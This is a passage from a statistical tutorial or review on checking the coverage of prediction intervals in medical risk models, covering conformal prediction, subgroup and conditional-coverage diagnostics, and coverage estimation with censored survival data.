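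Coverage can fall much further when more than the mix changes. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five classifiers for chronic kidney disease whose prediction sets had a 90% coverage target. On test cases from the original data set, coverage ranged from 80.3% to 98.4%, and four of the five classifiers met the target. On a second cohort, from the MIMIC-IV hospital database, coverage ranged from 20.6% to 24.7%. The study attributes the drop to differences between the cohorts rather than a failure of the conformal method.

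A new mix of the same kinds of patients could have lowered coverage this much only if some kinds already had coverage below 25% in the original data. More likely, the relation between the measurements and the disease also differed between the cohorts. Logistic regression returned exactly one label for every patient in the second cohort, so the size of its prediction sets did not indicate the drop in coverage.

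### Misses on one side

Even if coverage is right for each patient, the misses can fall mostly on one side of the interval. For the exponential survival curve with a 12-month median, the central 90% interval runs from 0.9 to 51.9 months. An interval from 1.8 to 120 months also has 90% coverage, but about 10% of patients die before the lower end and only 0.1% outlive the upper end. A patient who mistakes it for a central interval and uses the lower end to decide how soon to put their affairs in order will expect a 5% risk of dying before then, when the true risk is about 10%.

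A lower prediction bound of 1.8 months has the same early misses, but for a lower bound they are intended. The error is presenting the interval as central. To catch this, an analyst has to know what kind of interval the model is supposed to produce and count the misses on each side separately.

Even when misses below and above the interval are counted separately, errors can average out over the population. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, another forecaster, called "unfocused", sees μ but forecasts an equal mixture of the correct distribution and a copy shifted by one unit, upwards on some days and downwards on others. When the shift is upwards, the 90% interval runs from μ − 1.34 to μ + 2.34, and the outcome falls below it 9% of the time and above it 1% of the time. These percentages are reversed when the shift is downwards. Coverage is exactly 90% on both kinds of day, and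 over all days the misses are 5% on each side. Yet the intervals are off-centre every day, and they are 3.68 units wide when 3.29 would be enough.

### Infinite and empty intervals

Some methods have correct coverage without using any data. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe one that ignores the patient and returns the whole number line with probability 90% and an empty set otherwise. The whole number line always contains the outcome, so coverage is 90%. Because the choice between the two doesn't depend on the patient, coverage is also 90% for every age, diagnosis and hospital, and checking it by subgroup would not reveal the problem.

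Angelopoulos and colleagues include this method to illustrate a limit. They prove that if the covariates are continuous, any method that guarantees conditional coverage for every possible distribution must, for every patient, return an infinitely long set at least 90% of the time. Methods that return finite sets more often must accept a weaker guarantee or make assumptions about the data.

Reporting the average width would reveal the infinite intervals, but a milder version of the trick can make the average width smaller. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two doctors, Alice and Bob, whose patients recover within 4 years in 60% of cases and within 5 years in 80%. Alice tells every patient 0 to 4 years. Bob tells a random three-quarters of patients 0 to 5 years and the rest that they will recover immediately,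 so a patient who asked him twice could get two different answers. Both doctors have 60% coverage (0.75 × 80% for Bob), but Bob's intervals average only 3.75 years, compared with 4 for Alice's.

The trick is to give a fraction p of cases an interval at the higher level (1 − α)/p and the rest a single point. In a simulation with an 80% target, Min and colleagues gave 96% of cases an 83.3% interval and 4% a single point. Average length fell from 21.9 to 21.3, and coverage stayed at about 80%. Length fell because the errors formed two clusters far apart. Most of the interval spanned the gap between them, so raising the level added little length. With a single normal distribution at the 90% level, the trick would increase average length.

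Min and colleagues argue that a complicated method could accidentally do something similar to Bob's method, which nobody would use on purpose. Some conformal methods divide errors by an estimated spread, and that estimate can change each time the model is trained. A researcher who trained the model several times and reported the run with the shortest intervals would improve the average length without learning anything more about the patients. Min and colleagues suggest measuring how much the interval for the same case changes between runs.

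### Coverage after conformal calibration or tuning

If a model's own 90% intervals contain 90% of new outcomes, that is some evidence for the model, because a poor model could easily have failed the test. The same coverage is much weaker evidence after split conformal prediction, which gives about 90% coverage with any model. Much the same is true if all the interval widths have been multiplied by a constant chosen so that the intervals contain 90% of the outcomes in a large validation sample.

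marginaleffects' *Conformal prediction*, a tutorial for an R package, demonstrates this with a badly chosen model. It generates outcomes from a cubic curve, fits a straight line, and adds 95% intervals by a conformal method that uses cross-validation. The intervals contain 95.3% of the test outcomes. They do well in the middle of the data, where the line is close to the curve, and badly at both ends. In a second example, a Poisson model fitted to counts with much more variation than a Poisson distribution allows still has coverage of 89.7% against a 90% target.

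When the conformal method uses absolute errors, the coverage check also does not test the model's predicted spread. Suppose outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, and two models predict normal distributions with mean 0, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other with a standard deviation of 100. The errors depend only on the predicted mean, so both models receive the same conformal interval, about ±1.645 with a large calibration set, and have the same coverage. Cotton (2026) uses this argument in *Marginally Useful* to show that coverage after calibration puts no limit on how bad the original predictive distribution was.

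At the clinic, this kind of calibration produces the shared interval again. A model that predicts a change of 0 for everyone has the right mean for every patient, and with many calibration cases its conformal interval approaches ±3.85. More data makes the estimate of 3.85 more precise, but both groups still get the same interval.

Cotton calculates how much information this loses. Conformal methods can produce a full predictive distribution by placing the pooled distribution of past errors around each prediction. Cotton compares it with the true distribution by the average logarithm of the probability density that each gives to the actual outcome. With a large calibration set, the difference is

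E[log q*(Y | X)] − E[log π(Y | X)] = I(R; X),

where q* is the true density, π is the conformal one and R is the error, the outcome minus the prediction. I(R; X) is the mutual information between the error and the covariates, which measures how much a patient's covariates reveal about the distribution of the error. It is zero only if the errors have the same distribution for every kind of patient. No adjustment that ignores the covariates can reduce the gap.

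For the clinic, the gap is about 0.19, using natural logarithms. In Cotton's betting interpretation, a gambler who knows each patient's disease type and bets against a bookmaker whose odds come from the pooled distribution can grow their money at a long-run rate of I(R; X) per bet, or about 20% here. The bookmaker's 90% intervals would still have perfect marginal coverage.

Using the covariates can correct the intervals. If the analyst divides each error by the standard deviation for that type of patient, the 90% cut-off becomes 1.645, and multiplying it by the standard deviations of 1 and 3 gives the correct intervals of ±1.645 and ±4.935. Cotton points out that the improvement comes from estimating the spread, not from the conformal step. The result about the gap doesn't apply to such methods, and Cotton accepts that conformal prediction is often ideal when coverage itself is the goal,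 as in drawing up a shortlist. Cotton objects to how people present conformal prediction. For example, a table in the documentation of one widely used forecasting library gives it a tick under "Calibration Guarantee" but gives the bootstrap and quantile regression only a tilde.

*CLEAR* notes that a method can have perfect marginal coverage and still rank patients' uncertainty arbitrarily, so the widest intervals may not go to the least predictable patients. At the clinic, intervals of ±10 for stable patients and ±3.85 for unstable ones would have 90% coverage overall, even though the unstable patients should have the wider intervals.

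The coverage check is still useful for testing whether exchangeability holds, provided that the test cases come from where the model will be used. If the analyst splits one data set at random, the calibration and test cases are exchangeable by construction, so the check will fail only by chance. Test cases from a later year or another hospital can reveal a real problem, as they did for the kidney disease classifiers.

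The check can also reveal coding errors, but only those that affect calibration and test cases differently. If a programmer takes the cut-off from the errors on the training data, it will usually be too small and coverage will be too low. If the program mixes up the patients' covariates in the same way in both samples, the errors are larger in both, the intervals widen to match and coverage stays at 90%. Measuring coverage on the calibration sample itself tests nothing, because with 100 cases and the 91st smallest error as the cut-off, coverage is 91% for any model if no errors are tied.

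### A model of Alzheimer's disease

*Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (Hariharan, Gowda and Anala, 2026) reports coverage for a model of whole trajectories. It uses data on 2,039 participants in ADNI, a long-running North American study, and holds out 15% of them for testing. For each patient, the model samples 200 possible five-year futures, with visits every six months. Each future contains three biomarkers and a diagnosis of cognitively normal, mild cognitive impairment or dementia.

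The 90% intervals contained 94.1% of the values for a dementia severity score, 96.5% for the orientation part of a cognitive test and 89.4% for the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region that shrinks as the disease progresses. Hariharan and colleagues describe this as near-nominal coverage. The orientation intervals are somewhat too wide on average, since they miss 3.5% of values instead of 10%. Ties could explain part of the excess coverage, because both clinical scores change in steps.

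The model's diagnosis probabilities were least accurate for the cognitively normal diagnosis. Hariharan and colleagues measured accuracy by expected calibration error, which groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the observed frequency. The error was about 0.095 for cognitively normal, compared with 0.040 for mild cognitive impairment and 0.034 for dementia. The model underestimated people's chances of remaining cognitively normal. Among those it gave a 20–30% chance, a substantially higher share did so. Hariharan and colleagues think this is probably because they deliberately showed the model extra examples of patients whose diagnosis had changed.

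These results are compatible because the biomarker intervals and the diagnosis probabilities come from different parts of the model. Each sampled diagnosis influences the biomarkers at the next visit, but good coverage for biomarkers doesn't show that the diagnoses are right. The sampled futures also reached dementia too early. Among patients with mild cognitive impairment, the median time to dementia was 2.0 years, while Hariharan and colleagues give 3 to 5 years as the established figure.

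The coverage figures are averages over all test records and all forecast steps, so they don't show whether the biomarker intervals were right for each diagnosis. Hariharan and colleagues do not break coverage down by diagnosis, but they do break down the predicted uncertainty of the severity score, using 874 records, 121 of them from patients with dementia. The model predicts much more variation in these patients than in healthy ones, so it doesn't give everyone the same width, but the widths could still be wrong.

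If the coverage figures come from the same 874 records with equal weight, dementia patients make up 14% of them. Coverage in this group could then be as low as 57% for the severity score and 23% for hippocampal volume without changing the published averages. These are worst cases, not estimates. Calculating coverage separately for each diagnosis would give the actual figures.

The mix of patients also matters. Hariharan and colleagues tested the model on 300 people from another study, OASIS-3, in which established dementia is more common. Average accuracy across the three diagnoses fell from 88% to 75%, partly because the new data lacked some of the cognitive tests. They report the model's predicted uncertainty for this group too, but not the coverage of its intervals.

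## Measuring coverage within subgroups and across covariates

Ideally, an analyst would check coverage for every combination of covariates, not just for each diagnosis, but most combinations occur once in the data or not at all. This shortage of repeated cases also limits what any interval method can guarantee.

### Why no method can guarantee conditional coverage

*Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) and *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) prove versions of the limit described earlier. If the covariates are continuous, a method with guaranteed 90% conditional coverage must return infinitely long intervals at least 90% of the time. Vovk also covers classification, where the prediction set must include each possible label at least 90% of the time. With ten possible diagnoses, the set would contain at least nine of them on average.

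The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a method guarantees 90% conditional coverage, but 15% of the time, in some region of the covariates, it gives intervals shorter than a length C. Shrink the region until it contains one patient in a million. A training sample of 1,000 patients then has a 99.9% chance of including nobody from the region. Change the distribution inside the region only, so that outcomes there spread evenly over a range thousands of times longer than C. The training data will almost certainly be the same as before, so the method still gives short intervals about 15% of the time, and nearly all of them now miss the outcome. Coverage in the region is therefore at most about 85%, which contradicts the guarantee.

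The argument relies on a region that can shrink without limit, so it doesn't apply to a covariate value that many patients share, such as a blood group. A method can set the interval for a blood group from the patients in that group, and the interval can be narrow if there are enough of them. The argument also fails if the analyst assumes something about the distribution. For example, ordinary linear regression gives finite intervals with exact conditional coverage if the relation is linear and the errors are normal with constant variance.

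Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be easier, one that covers every group above a certain size instead of every patient. Issuing 99.5% intervals instead of 95% ones to everyone achieves this for groups of at least 10%, as noted earlier, and they proved that no method can do essentially better. If a method guarantees coverage of 1 − α in every group with a share of at least δ, and no exact covariate value has positive probability, the average length of its intervals is at least

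min over c from 0 to 1 of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ),

where L(p) is the shortest average length that gives marginal coverage p when the distribution is known. Setting c = 1 gives the simple method of issuing wider intervals to everyone. Smaller values of c describe a method that issues even wider intervals but sometimes returns an empty set.

If outcomes are normal with the same spread for everyone, this means intervals of ±2.81 standard deviations instead of ±1.96. Intervals of ±1.96 would already have the right coverage in every group, but a method that makes no assumptions must also work for distributions where they would not.

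### What remains possible

Barber and colleagues point out that patients care about coverage among people similar to them, not among arbitrary collections of dissimilar people. Restricting the groups makes useful guarantees possible. In the simplest case, the analyst divides patients into fixed categories and sets a separate conformal cut-off for each. Vovk proves that coverage is then at least 1 − α in every category, and advises against categories with fewer than about 100 cases.

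Groups can also overlap. Barber and colleagues calculate a cut-off for every group that contains the new patient and use the largest. This works if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data, as measured by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can separate in every possible way. For groups of patients within some distance of a central point, the VC dimension is one more than the number of covariates. The intervals can be close to the best of their kind if the VC dimension is small compared with δn/log²n, where n is the number of calibration cases. With more than about twice as many covariates as calibration cases, the guarantee again requires intervals as wide as those needed to cover every large group.

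Another approach is to assume that the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly with the covariates. Lei and Wasserman divide the covariates into small cells, calibrate within each, and make the cells smaller as the sample grows. Coverage within each cell holds for any distribution, and under smoothness conditions conditional coverage approaches the target. Convergence is slow with many covariates. Under one of their smoothness assumptions, and ignoring a logarithmic factor, halving the worst error in the intervals takes about 16 times as much data with one covariate and about 8,000 times as much with ten.

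Laplante (2026) explains in *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* that, with independent cases, a split conformal method gives every patient the same coverage at every nominal level exactly when the conformal score has the same distribution for every patient. A patient's coverage differs from the average by at most the largest vertical distance between the cumulative curve for that patient's scores and the curve for everyone's. For absolute errors at the clinic with stable and unstable patients, this distance is 24 percentage points. A shared 64% interval reaches this maximum, with coverage of 88% for stable patients and 40% for unstable ones. Dividing each error by the right standard deviation gives both groups the same distribution of scores and removes the difference in coverage.

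These theorems limit what a method can guarantee, but it may still have good conditional coverage for a particular population. The analyst needs test data to check this. The data can reveal poor coverage but can't rule it out everywhere, because a region with one patient in a million will almost never appear in the test set.

### Coverage by group, cluster and slab

The simplest diagnostic is Ĉ_g, the empirical coverage among the test cases in a named group g.

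Vovk tried this on a spam filter with a 95% coverage target. Over eight runs, the average coverage was 94.3%. It was 93.3% for messages with few dollar signs and 97.1% for messages with many. Coverage differed more between the two classes, at 90.9% for spam and 96.4% for genuine email. Separate cut-offs for the two classes brought both to 94.9%.

Checking coverage for one covariate at a time can miss faults that depend on a combination of covariates. Suppose that 90% prediction intervals have 80% coverage for older women and younger men and 100% coverage for older men and younger women, and that all four groups are the same size. Coverage is then 90% for women, men, older patients and younger patients. The problem appears only when patients are grouped by both age and sex. The number of combinations grows quickly as covariates are added, and ten yes-or-no covariates already give 1,024.

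The coverage gap summarises G groups in one number, the average distance from the target:

CovGap = (1/G) Σ |Ĉ_g − (1 − α)|.

Averaging the groups' coverage gaps, weighted by group size, estimates the average violation per patient. At the clinic, coverage for the two disease types differs from the target by 10 points. When there are no obvious groups, analysts often use a clustering algorithm to group patients with similar covariates, but the clusters may be unrelated to the coverage problem. If only one of many covariates affects coverage, each cluster can contain patients with both high and low values of it, so the differences in coverage average out.

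Worst-slab coverage searches for a bad region instead of fixing the groups beforehand. A slab contains all patients for whom a weighted sum of covariates, v·x, is between two limits a and b. The diagnostic is the lowest coverage in any slab that holds at least a share δ of the test cases:

WSC = min over v, a and b of the coverage among cases with a ≤ v·X_i ≤ b.

In practice, a program tries many random weightings v. The method misses regions that are not slab-shaped and works poorly with categorical covariates. It also tends to overstate undercoverage, because taking the minimum favours slabs where coverage is low by chance.

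### Coverage by interval width

Size-stratified coverage groups cases by the width of their intervals, which is useful when there are too many covariates to form sensible groups. If a model gives stable patients intervals of ±10 and unstable patients intervals of ±3.85, coverage is 100% among the wide intervals and 80% among the narrow ones, so the fault is visible without using the disease type.

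The same idea works without groups. Let Z be 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and let V be the interval width. Their correlation is

Cov(Z, V)/√(Var(Z) Var(V)),

which should be zero if the intervals have the right coverage for every patient. Correlation detects only linear relations. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of dependence that compares the joint distribution of Z and V with what independence would imply, can also detect curved ones.

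None of these three diagnostics can find a fault when all intervals have the same width, so the clinic's shared interval of ±3.85 would pass them all. Huang, Lam and Zhang give an extreme example in *Conditional Coverage Estimation for High-Quality Prediction Intervals*. The outcome is exactly 0 for 95% of cases and uniform between 0 and 1 for the rest, and the covariate shows which kind each case is. The narrowest 95% interval is the single point 0 for everyone, which gives 100% coverage for the first kind of case and 0% for the second. The diagnostics can also miss faults when widths vary, because groups with high and low coverage may have intervals of the same width.

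### The worst of twenty groups

Suppose an analyst checks 90% prediction intervals in 20 groups of 50 patients, and the true coverage is 90% in every group. Each group should have five misses on average, but the count varies by chance. The worst group has nine or more misses about 70% of the time, and its coverage averages 81.5% over repeated samples. An analyst who reports only the worst group will therefore usually make well-calibrated intervals look too narrow.

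A single group chosen in advance has a 5.8% probability of coverage at or below 82% by chance, but among 20 groups, about one would be expected to fall that low. The coverage gap counts deviations in both directions, so in this example it would average 3.3 points through chance alone.

The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted false alarm rate among the groups. With a 5% rate and 20 groups, each group is tested at 0.25%, so a group of 50 patients is flagged only if it has at least 13 misses, or coverage of 74% or less. This makes real faults hard to find. A group with true coverage of 80% would be flagged only 19% of the time, and it would need about 160 patients to have an 80% chance of being flagged.

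An analyst can avoid the penalty by searching for the worst group in one half of the test data and measuring its coverage in the other half. Because the second half was not used to choose the group, the coverage estimate is unbiased, although its margin of error is wider with fewer cases. The same split corrects the bias of worst-slab coverage. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* shows that bias in a simulation where hits were independent of the covariates, so true coverage was the same everywhere. The estimated worst-slab coverage still fell as the number of covariates rose.

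### Predicting which intervals will miss

*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, by Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, turns the search for bad regions into a prediction problem. If every patient's interval has a 90% chance of containing the outcome, then nobody can use the covariates to predict hits better than by stating 90% for each case. Better predictions are evidence of a fault. Their measure, the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT), takes four steps:

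1. Label each test case Z = 1 for a hit and Z = 0 for a miss. (Censored patients may have no known label.)
2. Divide the test cases into, say, five parts.
3. For each part, train a classifier on the other four to predict the probability of a hit, h(X), from the covariates.
4. For every case, subtract the loss of the classifier's prediction from the loss of the constant prediction 1 − α, and average the differences.

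With m test cases and a loss ℓ, the result is

ERT(h) = (1/m) Σ [ℓ(1 − α, Z_i) − ℓ(h(X_i), Z_i)].

The loss must be proper, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the prediction is the true probability. Squared error, (Z − h)², is one such loss.

At the clinic, the constant prediction of 0.9 has an expected squared error of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. A perfect classifier predicts nearly 1 for stable patients and 0.8 for unstable ones. Its expected squared errors are about 0 and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which average 0.08. The ERT is 0.09 − 0.08 = 0.01. Its square root, 0.1, corresponds to the 10-point difference between each group's coverage and 90%.

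A classifier that is less than perfect can only lower the expected result. Let p(x) be the true coverage at covariates x. For any prediction q, the expected squared error at x is

E[(Z − q)² | X = x] = p(x)(1 − p(x)) + (p(x) − q)².

The first term doesn't depend on the prediction, so it cancels when the classifier's loss is subtracted from the constant's. This leaves

E[ERT(h)] = E[(p(X) − (1 − α))²] − E[(p(X) − h(X))²].

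The first part is the true violation, averaged over patients. The second is the classifier's error, which can't be negative, so the expected ERT is never more than the true violation. If the clinic's classifier predicts 0.95 and 0.85 instead of 1 and 0.8, the ERT is 0.0075 instead of 0.01. An estimate from a finite test set can still exceed the true violation by chance, so it needs a margin of error.

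The proof depends on cross-validation, in which each prediction comes from a classifier fitted without that case. A chance pattern in four parts of the data therefore gives no advantage in the fifth, so the classifier can search thousands of possible groups without creating the bias that comes from picking the worst of twenty groups.

Braun and colleagues also construct a version that measures the average absolute violation, E|p(X) − (1 − α)|. This version uses the classifier only to decide whether each case's coverage is above or below the target. A case above the target contributes Z − (1 − α), and a case below it contributes (1 − α) − Z. The classifier that predicts 0.95 and 0.85 puts both groups on the correct side of the target, so this version gives the full 10 points. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error would be about 0.9 points.

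### How well the diagnostics work

Braun and colleagues compared the diagnostics on simulated data with eight covariates, only the first of which affects the spread of the outcome. They tested two kinds of 90% interval on 1,500 cases. One had the same conformal width for every case and an average absolute violation of 9.8 points. The other used the true quantiles and so had no violation.

| Diagnostic | Same width for everyone | Correct intervals |
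|---|---|---|
| Lowest coverage in any cluster | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Coverage gap over clusters | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Worst-slab coverage | 74.0% | 79.0% |
| Correlation between width and hits | 0.000 | 0.019 |
| ERT, absolute version | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |
| ERT, squared version | 0.009 | 0.000 |

Clustering barely distinguished the correct intervals from the incorrect ones. The rule for choosing the number of clusters gives about six here, and six equal clusters would have a coverage gap of about 1.5 percentage points by chance alone. Worst-slab coverage suggested a serious fault in both kinds of interval, and still did for the correct ones with 50,000 test cases. Grouping cases by outcome also gave a false alarm, because the most extreme outcomes lie outside even a correct interval. Only the two versions of ERT gave the right result for both kinds of interval.

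The simulation suits ERT because a good classifier can find one relevant covariate among eight more easily than a clustering algorithm can. Braun and colleagues also used eight real data sets, where the true violation is unknown. They treated higher ERT values as better because a classifier's expected ERT can't exceed the true violation. They scored each classifier by the average percentage it recovered of the highest ERT that any classifier reached on the same data set. Clustering recovered 34% for the absolute version and 11% for the squared version. LightGBM, a fast method combining many decision trees, recovered 69% and 46%. The best classifier, a neural network called TabICL, recovered 73% and 54% but needed a graphics processor to run quickly. Braun and colleagues recommend LightGBM and the absolute version as defaults.

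An ERT at or below zero is weak evidence of good coverage, since it can also mean that the classifier failed. For one method of predicting sets of labels for handwritten digits, the logarithmic-loss version of ERT was −0.216, while the absolute version gave an average violation of 15 points. Logarithmic loss penalises overconfident predictions heavily, so a classifier can correctly predict whether coverage for a case is above or below the target and still do worse than the constant prediction.

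The choice of loss can also change which method appears better. On a set of images in 100 categories, one conformal method had an absolute ERT of 0.7 points and another had 4.1, but logarithmic loss reversed the order. Braun and colleagues attribute the reversal to the first method producing more empty sets, which have zero coverage and which logarithmic loss penalises more.

Their comparison of conformal methods covers 12 regression data sets, with a 90% coverage target and ten runs for each. On the six data sets with a single outcome, intervals of the same width for everyone had an average absolute ERT of 7.2 points. The average was 5.4 points for the method that starts from estimated quantiles and 2.8 points for the method that divides errors by an estimated spread. These are estimates of lower bounds, so the true violations could be larger, but the comparison used the same type of classifier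 for every method.

Braun and colleagues conclude that better conditional coverage often comes with larger prediction sets. On these six data sets, one method that samples possible outcomes from a predictive model had an ERT of 3.7 points, with intervals 16–47% wider than the constant-width ones. But the trade-off isn't inevitable, since dividing by the estimated spread gave the lowest average ERT of these four methods, with intervals between 11% narrower and 12% wider than the constant-width ones.

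### Separating undercoverage from overcoverage

A patient whose interval is too narrow faces a different problem from one whose interval is too wide. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, separate the two with their Conditional Validity Index (CVI). Like Braun and colleagues, they train a classifier to predict hits. They then adjust its probabilities to match observed frequencies and average their distance from the target:

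CVI = (1/m) Σ |h(X_i) − (1 − α)|.

The CVI has an undercoverage part, from cases with h(X_i) below the target, and an overcoverage part, from cases above it. At the clinic, a perfect classifier would give a CVI of 10 points, with 5 from each part. Zhou and colleagues also report the percentage of cases that fall below the target by more than a chosen tolerance, and the average shortfall among those cases. With a tolerance of 5% of the target, the limit is 85.5% coverage. Half the clinic's patients fall below that limit, and their coverage is on average 10 points below the target.

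The CVI treats the classifier's probabilities as correct, so errors in them can look like faults in the intervals. Suppose true coverage is 90% for everyone, but the classifier predicts 85% for a random half of the patients and 95% for the rest. The CVI would be 5 points even though there is no violation. The squared version of ERT would be −0.0025 on average, and the absolute version would be zero. Zhou and colleagues prove that the CVI approaches the true violation as the data grow, and they average over five random splits to reduce noise, but the CVI isn't a lower bound on the true violation.

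ERT can make the same separation without losing this property, by scoring predictions above and below the target separately. Braun and colleagues checked this by testing correct 90% intervals against an 80% target. As expected, the overcoverage part was about 10 points and the undercoverage part was about zero.

The CVI also differs from ERT in that it evaluates the procedure that produces the intervals rather than one fitted set of intervals, because Zhou and colleagues define coverage at x as an average over training samples. For conformal intervals with absolute errors, they prove that coverage at each x converges to a fixed value as the sample grows, but, as with the clinic's shared interval, this value need not be 1 − α.

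Either method estimates coverage for each patient. A doctor might want to see these estimates, but the analyst should first check that they are calibrated. Huang and colleagues group cases by estimated coverage and compare the average estimate in each group with the observed share of hits. This check is necessary but weak, because at the clinic an estimate of 90% for every patient would pass it.

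### Chosen groups and learned groups

Vovk writes that if a model is 95% accurate overall but wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women, both groups can be unhappy with calling 5% the error rate. To find out whether its prediction intervals are fair to both, a hospital must measure coverage separately for men and women. A low ERT is not enough to show this, because ERT averages over all patients and can be low even when coverage is very poor in a small group.

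For example, suppose that 2% of patients have 50% coverage and everyone else has 90%. The average absolute violation is 0.8 points. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error of the ERT would usually be about 1 point, so the fault could easily go unnoticed. An analyst who had specified the group beforehand would find about 10 misses among its 20 patients instead of the expected 2. If the group's coverage were 90%, the probability of 10 or more misses would be less than one in 100,000.

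A classifier is better at finding faults that nobody thought to look for. With enough data, it could find low coverage among older women and younger men that doesn't show up in separate checks by age and sex. But it can only use covariates that are in the data, and the ERT doesn't identify which patients are affected. To find them, the analyst can look at the cases with the lowest predicted coverage, describe them in terms a doctor would recognise, and measure coverage in new data for patients who fit that description. Without new data, the coverage estimate for this group can be biased in the same way as the estimate for the worst of twenty subgroups.

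For the Alzheimer's model in the previous section, diagnosis is an obvious way to group patients. The 121 records from patients with dementia would give a standard error of 2.7 points at 90% coverage if they were independent. Repeated records of the same patient would increase that error, and they also affect the learned diagnostics. If one patient's visits are split across cross-validation folds, the classifier can identify the patient from their covariates and predict a miss because their other visits were misses. The ERT could then be high even if coverage is correct for every kind of patient. Keeping all of a patient's records in the same fold prevents this.

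## Estimating interval coverage when event times are censored

All the checks so far begin by marking each outcome as a hit or a miss. Right censoring can make this impossible, because a patient whose follow-up ended before death may die inside or outside the interval. Some censored cases are still definite hits or misses, depending on when follow-up ended and the kind of interval the model produced.

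### Censored cases that settle coverage

The table shows what the analyst knows about an interval from L to U, a lower bound at L, and an upper bound at U.

| Last observation | Lower bound L | Upper bound U | Interval L to U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death before L | Miss | Hit | Miss |
| Death between L and U | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| Death after U | Hit | Miss | Miss |
| Censored before L | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
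| Censored between L and U | Hit | Unknown | Unknown |
| Censored after U | Hit | Miss | Miss |

A lower bound on survival time needs the least follow-up to check. If a patient is alive at 20 months, a lower bound of 2 months was correct, even if the patient is censored at that point. For an upper bound or a two-sided interval, a censored patient who has outlived the upper limit is a known miss, but no censored patient can be confirmed as covered, because that requires observing the event before the upper limit.

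### An example with half the cases censored

Suppose survival time T and censoring time C are independent and exponentially distributed, each with a mean of one year. Death comes before censoring in half the cases. The correct 90% lower bound on T is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 years, or 38 days.

A patient is still alive and under observation at the bound with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The other 19% divide equally into deaths before the bound (9.5%) and patients censored before it (9.5%). Different ways of handling the censored patients give different estimates of coverage:

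| Method | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|
| Use only observed deaths | 81% |
| Treat every censoring time as a death | 81% |
| Drop only the unsettled cases | 89.5% |
| Count every censored case as covered | 90.5% |
| Weight the observed deaths (IPCW, explained below) | 90% |

Using only observed deaths underestimates coverage because it leaves out mostly long survivors. Counting every censored case as covered overestimates it because a few of the patients censored before the bound also die before it. These patients are only 0.5% of the total here, but there would be more if the bound were later.

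Without assumptions about the censoring, the data show only that coverage is between 81% and 90.5%. The lower limit treats all unsettled cases as misses and the upper limit treats them all as hits, so the gap equals the share of unsettled cases. More patients would make both limits more precise but wouldn't bring them closer together. If patients dropped out because they were about to die, true coverage could be 81% with the same records.

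Some analysts report the midpoint of the two limits, which is 85.75% here. *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Wang, Levis and colleagues, 2026) notes that *Doubly Robust Conformalized Survival Analysis with Right-Censored Data* (Sesia and Svetnik, 2025) used such a midpoint as a point estimate, and that the midpoint is not guaranteed to approach the true value.

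The limits are much further apart for upper bounds. The correct 90% upper bound is 2.3 years. By then, 49.5% of patients have died, 49.5% have been censored, and 1% are still under observation. Coverage could therefore be anywhere from 49.5% to 99%. For the correct central 90% interval, from 0.051 to 3.0 years, the limits are 45% and 94.9%.

Exactly 90% of observed deaths fall inside that central interval, but only because the excess of early misses happens to cancel the shortage of late ones. Of these deaths, 9.75% come before the interval and 0.25% after it, when the correct figure is 5% on each side. If censoring were three times as frequent as death, only 81% of observed deaths would fall inside the same correct interval.

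### Weighting the observed deaths

Inverse probability of censoring weighting (IPCW) corrects for missing late deaths by giving more weight to the late deaths that were observed. In the example, a patient who would die at one year has a 37% chance of still being under observation then. Each observed death at one year therefore gets a weight of 1/0.37 = 2.7, so that it also represents similar patients who left observation before they died.

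Let Δ be 1 if the analyst observed the death and 0 if not, and let H be 1 if the survival time is inside the interval and 0 if not. Let

G(t | x) = P(C ≥ t | X = x)

be the probability that a patient with covariates x is still uncensored at time t. The IPCW estimate of coverage for n patients is

(1/n) Σ Δ_i H_i / G(T_i | X_i).

The formula never needs an unknown T_i, because Δ_i is zero for every censored patient. To see why it works, fix a patient's covariates and survival time. H and G(T | X) are then fixed too, and only Δ is random. If censoring is independent of survival given the covariates, Δ is 1 with probability G(T | X), so

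E[ΔH / G(T | X)] = E[H × G(T | X) / G(T | X)] = E[H].

The last term is the coverage. In the example, a death at time t has density e^(−t), the chance of observing it is e^(−t), and its weight is e^t. Integrating the product of the three from 0.105 to infinity gives 0.9. With the same weights, the central interval has the correct 5% of misses on each side.

The analyst has to estimate G, usually by treating censoring as the event and death as the end of observation. Cwiling, Perduca and Bouaziz (2023) explain in *A Comprehensive Framework for Evaluating Time to Event Predictions* that the Kaplan–Meier method, which estimates a survival curve without covariates, is enough if censoring depends on neither survival nor the covariates. Otherwise, the analyst needs a model of how censoring depends on the covariates.

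Farina, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Kuchibhotla (2025), in *Doubly Robust and Efficient Calibration of Prediction Sets*, use the formula above and a second version that divides by the sum of the weights instead of n:

Σ [Δ_i H_i / G(T_i | X_i)] / Σ [Δ_i / G(T_i | X_i)].

The sum of the weights equals n on average but varies from sample to sample. The first version, which survey statisticians call the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, can give a coverage above 100% if a sample contains several deaths with very large weights. The second version, the Hájek estimator, never exceeds 100% and often has a lower variance.

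### Coverage among patients still alive at a later time

Doctors often update a forecast during follow-up, for instance for patients who are still alive three years after diagnosis. The coverage that matters is then the coverage among patients who survive to the prediction time τ. If β stands for this coverage, it satisfies

E[1{T > τ} × (H − β)] = 0,

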